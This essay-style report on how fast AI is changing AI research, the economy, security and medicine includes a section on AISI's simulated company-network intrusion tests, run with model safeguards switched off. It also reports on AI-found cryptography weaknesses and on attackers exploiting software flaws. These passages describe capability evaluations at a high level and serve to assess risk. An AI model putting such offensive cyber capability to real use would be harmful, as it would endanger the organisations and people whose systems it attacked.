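Code per engineer rose more than fivefold between spring and summer, while METR's estimate of the pace of progress only doubled over a year. Anthropic said that the earlier eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for more of it, including tools they would once have done without. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same, but no manager would have paid someone to spend that long on it.

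METR's trials with programmers showed why staff opinion is weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

The 26% figure comes closest to measuring AI R&D automation because it covers the whole job, not just the coding. If Claude did all of that 26% and people did the remaining 74% as before, the same staff could do $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as much work. People presumably also do their own share faster with AI's help, so this result is compatible with METR's estimate. But Claude models rated Claude's work, which people still supervised, and a modest change in what counts as "leading" a project could change the figure substantially.

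Anthropic also has evidence about research judgement from a project on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between poor and perfect supervision. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-sized models.

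In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These results do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when a person chose badly. The improvement over five months is more informative, because Anthropic tested every model on the same moments.

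### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day by mid-August. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would come to over $150,000. These figures use OpenAI's customer prices, which may be far above its own computing costs.

For every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days. This is measured in running time, so an agent that watches a training run overnight is credited with a day's work even if nothing goes wrong. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025, but they had far more computing power to run them on. The decline in requests for technical help may be more revealing. Researchers posted fewer and fewer of them in a main internal channel, and one support team stopped holding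 office hours.

People still made the important decisions. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks that AI can't do take up a growing share of researchers' effort. OpenAI sells the coding agents whose popularity it is measuring, so this admission is more credible than its usage figures.

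According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the new data to argue that benchmarks had badly misled forecasters. Benchmark trends implied that by September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks in four attempts out of five. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length OpenAI observed in its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length Google observed (about 9 minutes).

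The twelve-minute figure is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of several hours, because it is based on a much stricter standard of 80% success and because real tasks vary so much that AI can fail some short ones and finish some long ones. Researchers also sometimes ask for things that can't be done, as Naam discusses, but that doesn't easily explain a hundredfold gap. The gap also helps to explain why firms outside AI get less from these systems than benchmark scores would suggest, since their work is at least as messy as a researcher's.

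Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

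In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true, because ideas get harder to find and AI could be supplying much of the extra research effort the lab needs just to keep the trend straight. However, a remark in an interview about new products is weaker evidence than a measured index, and a company with a model to sell has an obvious reason to make such a claim.

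The case for a speed-up is therefore strong at Anthropic, plausible at OpenAI and weak at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score on its index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

### Data centres and GDP

The clearest effect of AI in national statistics comes from building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. He puts the gain at about 0.6% when he includes the accompanying stock market boom, which encourages shareholders to spend more. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

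These effects are small compared with the sums involved, because the United States imports much of the equipment. Statisticians calculate GDP as

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

where $C$ is household consumption, $I$ is investment, $G$ is government spending on goods and services, $X$ is exports and $M$ is imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on foreign chips. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $70 million, so GDP rises by only $30 million.

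Even that $30 million is a gain in output, not in productivity. If builders work longer hours to put up the data centre, output and hours both rise, so output per hour may not change. The data centre raises productivity only later, if its computers help a nurse finish her notes faster or an accountant handle more clients.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If data-centre spending on domestic goods and labour rises from 1% to 1.5% of GDP in a year, it adds half a percentage point to that year's growth. If it stays at 1.5% the following year, it adds nothing, and if it falls back to 1%, it subtracts half a point. Chips also lose their value quickly. A company that buys $100 billion worth and replaces them after five years has to spend $20 billion a year just to maintain its stock, and GDP is measured without subtracting the value that the old chips have lost.

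AI companies' sales are a better sign of value than their construction, because customers pay for what they expect to use. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that combined revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth has since been uneven. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports Anthropic revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up 47% from the previous quarter, while OpenAI's sales hardly grew in the autumn.

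At those rates the two companies together earn about $120 billion a year, or 0.4% of US GDP, and part of that comes from customers abroad. If their sales kept rising by 47% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, they would reach about $2.6 trillion in two years. That would be almost 9% of today's GDP, so either AI companies' growth will soon slow a lot or the wider economy will change visibly after only a short lag.

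### Productivity and jobs

In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that *The AI productivity take-off is finally visible*. He estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and firms can raise output per worker for a while by not hiring, so one good year is not enough to distinguish the start of a real AI effect from an ordinary good year.

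Surveys of firms show little effect from AI so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years. About nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms, even though most of the firms used it. The executives themselves used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week.

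Such light use could hardly have had a larger effect, since an hour and a half is only about 4% of a forty-hour week. If AI made people 25% more productive during that time, their total output would rise by 1%, which few executives would notice among changes in prices, customers and staff. Many firms that reported "no effect" therefore probably had a small one. The same firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or roughly half a percentage point a year. That would be welcome, but at that rate a country would be only about 7% richer after fifteen years.

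Employment has also changed little. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 and hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month.

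Companies' explanations for job cuts are not very reliable. A manager who hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, and one who leaves posts empty never has to announce a cut. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction has 319,000 more workers than its usual trend would predict. So far, building AI may have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of it, though the construction jobs will last only as long as the boom.

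National averages can also hide job losses in small groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Their employment fell 13% relative to that of workers in less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates hurt some of the same employers, especially software firms, so AI may not account for the whole decline. If the finding is right, the first jobs to go are those new graduates would have taken, and the unemployment rate would be slow to reflect the loss.

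### Stanford's twelve indicators

Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab checks for signs that growth is taking off. Its *Takeoff Tracker* follows twelve data series and compares each with what past behaviour would predict. Three of the series come from a list that the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus drew up in 2021. In mid-2026 the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

| Result | Indicators |
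|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and output per hour; real interest rates; energy use; two measures of how far machines could make more machines without labour |
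| Contradictory evidence | None |

To rate an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, then simulate thousands of ways the series might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A result in the top fifth of those simulations counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth as strong. Five of the twelve indicators reached at least the mild category, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

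Both indicators in the strong category have been climbing since long before ChatGPT, and they score highly on the test because the climb has continued. The researchers designed the test this way because they would expect a lasting shift from labour to capital before a takeoff. But these indicators would score well even if AI had contributed nothing. The indicators most directly tied to living standards, such as output and productivity, are all neutral.

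Interest rates reflect what investors expect. If people thought they would be several times richer in ten years, they would have less reason to save now, and borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Real interest rates were somewhat high in mid-2026 but within their historical range. Bond investors evidently did not expect explosive growth soon, though they could be wrong.

### Free chatbots and unmeasured output

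The economy may have changed more than economic statistics show. Many people use AI without paying for it, and national accounts leave out most of the consumer surplus they get.

Economists can estimate the missing value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked American users this about going without generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. Multiplying that by about 82 million users and twelve months gives roughly $97 billion for 2024, many times what the AI companies earned from American consumers.

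The result is easy to overstate. When people name a price for giving up their chatbot, they may not consider that they would go back to search engines, books and friends. Some users value a chatbot because it helps them at work, and part of that benefit already appears in GDP. Also, $97 billion was only about a third of one percent of US output in 2024.

National accounts also miss gains that matter more for this question. When a firm writes software for its own use, statisticians value it largely by what it cost to write. Suppose a programmer who earns $100,000 used to finish one program a year and now finishes five with AI. The accounts still show software worth about $100,000, plus the cost of the AI. Some of the benefit will appear later if the extra programs help the firm sell more, but the accounts put almost no value on the extra programs themselves. The same goes for a better training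 method that an AI company invents and keeps secret. Official figures are therefore a particularly poor measure of the kind of work in which AI has advanced fastest.

Firms also spend time retraining staff and redesigning jobs around a new technology. Statisticians count this investment as a cost, so they underestimate productivity at first and overestimate it later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern *The Productivity J-Curve*, after the shape of its graph.

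If true growth were 10% a year and official growth 2%, statisticians would have to miss another 8% of GDP, or about $2.4 trillion, every year. Even if the value of free chatbots had risen tenfold in the two years after 2024, counting it would have added only about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. That would be a serious omission, but growth would still be far below what anyone would call explosive. People also argued that official statistics missed growth from the internet, but Chad Syverson found in 2017 that free digital services were worth much less than the roughly $3 trillion a year that the United States had lost to slower productivity growth since 2004.

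Some evidence does not depend on prices. Unemployment is low, most firms have not changed how many people they employ, and energy use is growing at its usual rate. This is compatible with a hidden boom in entertainment, tutoring and advice, but not with one in houses, surgery or factory goods. Mismeasurement probably explains a modest part of the gap between AI research and the economy, mostly in digital goods.

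### Electricity and computers

Important new technologies normally affect output slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how long American factories took to benefit from electricity. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Their share reached half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

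Most of the delay came from the need for new buildings. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned a long shaft that drove every machine through belts, so owners packed the machines close to the shaft on several floors. When owners switched to electricity, they at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then lay out the factory on one floor in the order of the work, but this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money.

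Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The microprocessor was then sixteen years old, but productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995. It rose from around 1.5% a year to around 3%, and fell back after a decade.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI in late 2026 is about where factory electricity was in 1886. Weak productivity figures at this stage are therefore poor evidence that AI will never matter much, because both long-run optimists and people who expect a permanent lag would predict them.

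AI has spread much faster than electricity did, because anyone with a phone can use it without new wiring. But in David's account, the slow part was reorganising work around the new technology. Much of the AI in offices today is used like the big electric motors that replaced steam engines in factories whose layout stayed the same. A clerk, for example, uses it to draft the same letter for the same manager to approve. An AI agent that could redesign the whole procedure and then carry it out, as neither motors nor desktop computers could, would shorten the reorganisation considerably. Hospitals and builders would still have to change their premises, their contracts and the rules they work under.

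The size of past gains is as relevant as their timing. When computers finally raised productivity growth, they added about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. A similar gain from AI would be welcome in almost every country, but it would fall well short of the 10–15% that Dario Amodei has suggested.

### Which came first

In 2025, Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate ordinary jobs widely before it could fully replace researchers. Some evidence is now available, and strictly speaking, the prediction has not failed. No AI company has replaced its researchers, and Google's engineers still steer or contribute to most of their code changes.

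Still, events so far have happened in the opposite order to the one they described. Anthropic's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as before, and Claude leads perhaps a quarter of the company's research work. Elsewhere, about nine in ten firms have noticed no effect on jobs or output. The typical OpenAI researcher uses more AI in a day than many office workers use in months.

Part of this difference comes from how people measure AI research and the wider economy. AI companies report hours of agent time and lines of code, whereas other organizations report finished output. If a hospital counted the words AI wrote for it, its figures would look dramatic too. Comparing outcomes is fairer. Anthropic's models are improving faster, but the pace of progress at Google DeepMind looks about as unchanged as productivity at an ordinary firm, even though AI writes most of Google DeepMind's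 code.

Much of what AI does inside these companies, such as writing code, fixing broken software and monitoring computers, is ordinary work that banks and retailers also pay for. Erdil and Barnett could reasonably count it as the first wave of job automation. That would support their view that AI's economic value comes from everyday tasks. It would give less support to their prediction about the order, because the everyday tasks that AI has learned first are the ones that speed up AI research.

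OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This would not fully replace human researchers, but if OpenAI succeeds, ordinary work in most industries would have about sixteen months to change before research does. Electricity and computers both spread much more slowly than that. If OpenAI is five or ten years late, Erdil and Barnett could still be right.

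## Military and cyber uses

Some security uses of AI could advance about as fast as AI research, years before most civilian uses. An intelligence agency whose AI can break into a rival's network can use it the same day, while a hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy inspectors before AI changes how it treats patients. Other security uses depend on factories and would be much slower.

### Why security could come first

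A government that fears a rival is a single, rich and determined buyer, so it can afford a very high cost per task and doesn't have to wait for millions of customers to change their habits. It can also use a model the public has never heard of, so economists might see no sign of the change.

Attackers can also tolerate failure. If an AI agent breaks into a certain kind of network in three attempts out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$. An architect couldn't work with that success rate, because someone would have to check every plan and redo seven out of ten. The attacker's advantage shrinks if failed attempts alert the defenders.

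Success at hacking is also easy to check, since the agent either gets the file or doesn't. Hacking therefore belongs with the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues expect to accelerate first. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR's doubling time for software tasks is about 4.3 months. Hacking skill seems to rise with coding skill, so a company that trains AI to speed up its own research will probably also make it better at hacking.

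Intelligence analysis is nearly as well suited to AI, because agencies collect far more messages and images than their staff can examine. Military planning is harder for AI to learn because the same war can't be fought repeatedly to compare plans, which leaves little reliable feedback.

Large armed forces are also slow to adopt new tools. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together come to at most about 0.1% of one year's defence budget. In December 2025 it offered chatbots to its roughly three million staff, but an officer who drafts memos with one is using it much as an office worker would. Small, secretive cyber and intelligence units are more likely to change quickly than whole armies.

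### A simulated company network

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI deliberately left no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still broke in on every run they completed. The times and costs below are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

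| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At these prices, an attacker doesn't need a government's budget. The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built some of their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

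AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. They are more relevant to a government, which might obtain a version without safeguards. But nobody was defending the network during the test, and a real security team might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

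OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models, but one simulated network is limited evidence about many real systems. The security company Irregular also tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved a challenge in the top tier.

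### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI has also made mathematical discoveries with direct military value. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics.

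A code can have a weakness and still be unbreakable in practice. Suppose a discovery reduces the work of breaking a key from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{100}$. The attack is now 268 million times faster, but a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Two days before the joint statement, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement does not contradict this, because they did not claim they could read anyone's messages.

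The government still considered the matter urgent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. A discovery in 2027 could then expose messages from 2020, and switching to better codes later would not protect them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers also expect attacks to improve.

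The companies found these weaknesses within months, but replacing cryptography takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to finish switching their own systems, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and armies with older equipment will find it harder to move so fast.

### Finding, exploiting and fixing flaws

The same delay affects ordinary software flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November. That is over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). Among flaws that AI discovered, the share was about 1% in July, according to *Just 1%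 of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

A stable share is not very reassuring, because if the total number of registered flaws doubles and the share exploited stays at 1.4%, attackers are exploiting twice as many. The total is also an unreliable measure, because more organisations may now be registering flaws. For that reason, the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock never calculates the share. It counted 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026.

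Official lists also miss some attacks. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a health-records system used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. Attackers began exploiting newly published flaws within a day. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was on the US government's list of exploited flaws (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*).

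AI is finding software flaws much faster than maintainers are fixing them. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of flaws that its AI had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though maintainers may have made some fixes that the record doesn't show.

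Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an agent try anything, but a hospital that lets an agent change its computers at night might find in the morning that ward staff can't open patients' records. Defence therefore depends on how quickly ordinary organisations adopt AI, while an attack needs only one capable group.

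So far the damage has been smaller than this imbalance might suggest. In early November British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both could be true if some attackers had replaced older tools with AI. The NCSC found that the attacks using AI exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that basic precautions would have stopped nearly all of them.

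### Drones, shells and ships

AI can improve a weapon's software quickly, but people still have to build the weapon. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that major American weapons programmes expected to take almost twelve years on average to deliver an initial capability. AI could shorten the design work and some of the paperwork, but it would do less to shorten the years spent on test flights, shipbuilding and crew training.

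Increasing production of even simple weapons can take years. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 heavy artillery shells a month. The US Army aimed for 100,000 a month by late 2025, but by that summer had reached only about 40,000. Ukraine had more success with cheaper weapons, going from a few thousand drones in 2022 to about two million in 2024, by its government's count. Small drones use parts that civilian factories already produce in bulk, and they don't need to last for decades. AI that steers drones could therefore affect a war within a year or two, while AI-designed warships would take longer because shipyards would first have to build them.

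### Could a lead in AI research win a war?

Kokotajlo argues that AI could determine who holds power before it changes economic output. His argument and the arms race in *AI 2027* both depend on turning a lead in AI into power over rivals. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power.

When AI progress is faster, a lead of the same length in time gives a larger advantage in capability. Suppose one country is three months behind another. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is $2^{0.25} \approx 1.2$ times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is $2^3 = 8$ times as capable.

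But three months is too short to build much. A leader in that position would have to win with the weapons it already had, plus better software. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple way to compare such forces in 1916. If every weapon on each side can fire at the other, two forces are evenly matched when

$$q_1 N_1^2 = q_2 N_2^2$$

where $N$ is the number of weapons and $q$ is how effective each one is. A force outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as effective. On these assumptions, AI that made each drone eight times as effective would not quite be enough to beat an industrial power with three times as many.

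By the same formula, a cyberattack that grounded two thirds of the enemy's drones before the battle would help as much as making one's own drones nine times as effective, and it would need no factory. Modern armies also depend on fuel, satellites and communications, and an attacker may need to break only one of them. Cyberattacks are the strongest argument that software alone could give a decisive advantage. But the attack would have to work on systems that people are actively defending, and the attacker would have to win the war before the enemy repaired them.

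To attack a nuclear-armed enemy and be safe from retaliation, an attacker would have to disable almost all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once, including submarines at sea that have little contact with outside networks. An AI's success in breaking into a simulated company is very weak evidence that AI could do this.

A lead may also be brief. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models in cyber tests by 6 to 10 months. It has since found a smaller gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the latest jump as quickly. Spies can also steal a model, as they do in *AI 2027*. When two companies separately find weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other, a third laboratory in another country might too.

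A country that led only in AI research could gain a large advantage in espionage and sabotage, perhaps enough to overwhelm a weak opponent. That lead would probably not be enough to defeat a large, nuclear-armed industrial power unless it lasted long enough for the country to turn it into weapons. If AI-run factories multiplied as quickly as *AI 2027* imagines, a year or two might be long enough, but by then the civilian economy would be changing as well.

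### What governments fear, and what civilians gain

In their talks in late 2026, the United States and China focused particularly on military uses of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America, although neither government put this in a written statement. After a summit in September, Washington had announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Both governments evidently fear an accident or a hasty attack. This doesn't mean they fear job losses less, since those are mostly a domestic matter.

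Military spending on chips could also prolong the gap between fast AI research and slow change in the wider economy, while adding little to output. An extra $100 billion a year on military AI, if all spent within the United States, would add about 0.3% to GDP, even if civilian services such as health care did not change. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that military research had little lasting effect on productivity, which is a reason not to expect a much larger gain.

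Security spending can still prevent serious harm. More than 100 companies warned in August that hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In 2017 the WannaCry attack forced England's National Health Service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Better defences would have prevented those cancellations, but they would not have made treatment faster than it was before the attack.

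Secrecy can work against civilians. WannaCry's makers used a hacking tool that had leaked from the National Security Agency, which had kept the underlying flaw secret for years. Useful military inventions may also reach the public late. The United States launched its first GPS satellite in 1978, but civilians did not get the system's full accuracy until 2000.

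## Disease: discovery, trials and delivery

Medical inventions reach the public late even when nobody keeps them secret. A company that discovers a drug has to show that the drug works and is safe. Patients then need somebody to diagnose them, prescribe the drug and pay for it. AI could make discovery much faster without speeding up the later steps much.

### From idea to patient

More intelligence would help at every step, but at some steps most of the time goes on waiting.

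| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding something in the body for a drug to act on | Analysing data and proposing experiments | Growing cells, for days or weeks |
| Designing the drug | Predicting which molecules will work | Making the molecules and trying them |
| Animal tests | Choosing and planning the tests | Months of observation |
| Early trials in small groups (Phases I and II) | Choosing doses and matching patients to trials | Waiting for patients to respond |
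| Large trials (Phase III) | Finding hospitals and patients | Waiting for outcomes, often for years |
| Approval | Drafting the application | The regulator's review |
| Delivery | Diagnosis and planning | Training staff and stocking clinics |

Suppose discovery takes 3 years, and trials and approval take 7. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to $0.3 + 7 = 7.3$ years. Halving the time for trials and approval would save 3.5 years, more than the 3 years that instant discovery would save.

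Faster discovery could still lead to many more drugs. If laboratories found ten times as many candidates a year, ten times as many could finish their trials after the initial wait, as long as somebody paid for the trials and enough patients volunteered.

Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, according to Ruxandra Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Even in Phase III, the last and most expensive stage, the success rate is about 58%. Trials can also be very long. A Phase III trial for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. It has to be that big because researchers must wait for enough people to break a bone, and few do in any one year.

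### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The 7.3-year example treats discovery as a single task. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks and asks how much faster a field would progress with AI on the same budget. The answer depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

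A parameter $\theta$ sets the strength of these bottlenecks. If $\theta$ is 1, progress depends on the ordinary average of output across tasks, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. If $\theta$ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. This matches the weak-link model of the whole economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

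Let $s$ be the share of research spending that goes on machines, materials and buildings instead of people, which is about one third. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do after AI has taken over the others. If $\theta$ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at everything they do, progress speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\left[\rho\,(1-s)\right]^2}$$

The denominator is squared because automation helps a laboratory in two ways. The automated tasks no longer delay its work, and it can spend the money it saves on the tasks that remain. If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the factor is $1/(0.75 \times \tfrac23)^2 = 4$.

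| What becomes infinitely productive | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines, materials and buildings do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything they do now | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

Even if AI were brilliant at the tasks it took over, it would have to take over about half of what researchers do now to make progress ten times as fast. Benjamin Jones thinks this could happen in software and pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but that progress might speed up only modestly in drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It won its creators a Nobel Prize and made one important task radically faster, but did not by itself speed up drug design very much.

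Another bottleneck in health is that people can die from the failure of any of several organs. Many patients cured of heart disease would die of cancer or dementia a few years later. Much longer lives would require progress against many diseases at once.

The value of −1 comes from a study that Benjamin Jones co-wrote, which found about that figure for the typical field among the hundreds it covered. The study measured the effects of changing the people on a team, which may differ from the effects of improving machines. The model probably underestimates how long a drug would take to arrive, because it assumes a laboratory can speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them, and more spending can't shorten a five-year follow-up. It may also underestimate the number of drugs, because it holds the research budget fixed, and investors would probably spend more if research became more productive.

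### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period begins once developers have built what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could happen as early as 2026. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results Amodei imagines, including ways to prevent and treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and to eliminate most cancers.

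Amodei thinks biologists underrate AI because they see it as a tool for analysing their data. He has in mind an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments, directing robots or human assistants to run them, and inventing new ways of measuring things. In terms of Benjamin Jones's model, he expects $\rho$ to become very small.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another,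 so AI systems could work on them all at once. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei acknowledges that cells grow at their own pace, that animal experiments can take months, and that studies of people can take years or decades. He adds that good data are scarce and that the body is so complicated that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Because some experiments must follow others, he is very sceptical that even powerful AI could achieve a century of progress in one year. He is optimistic that new cures would reach poor countries quickly but does not consider this guaranteed.

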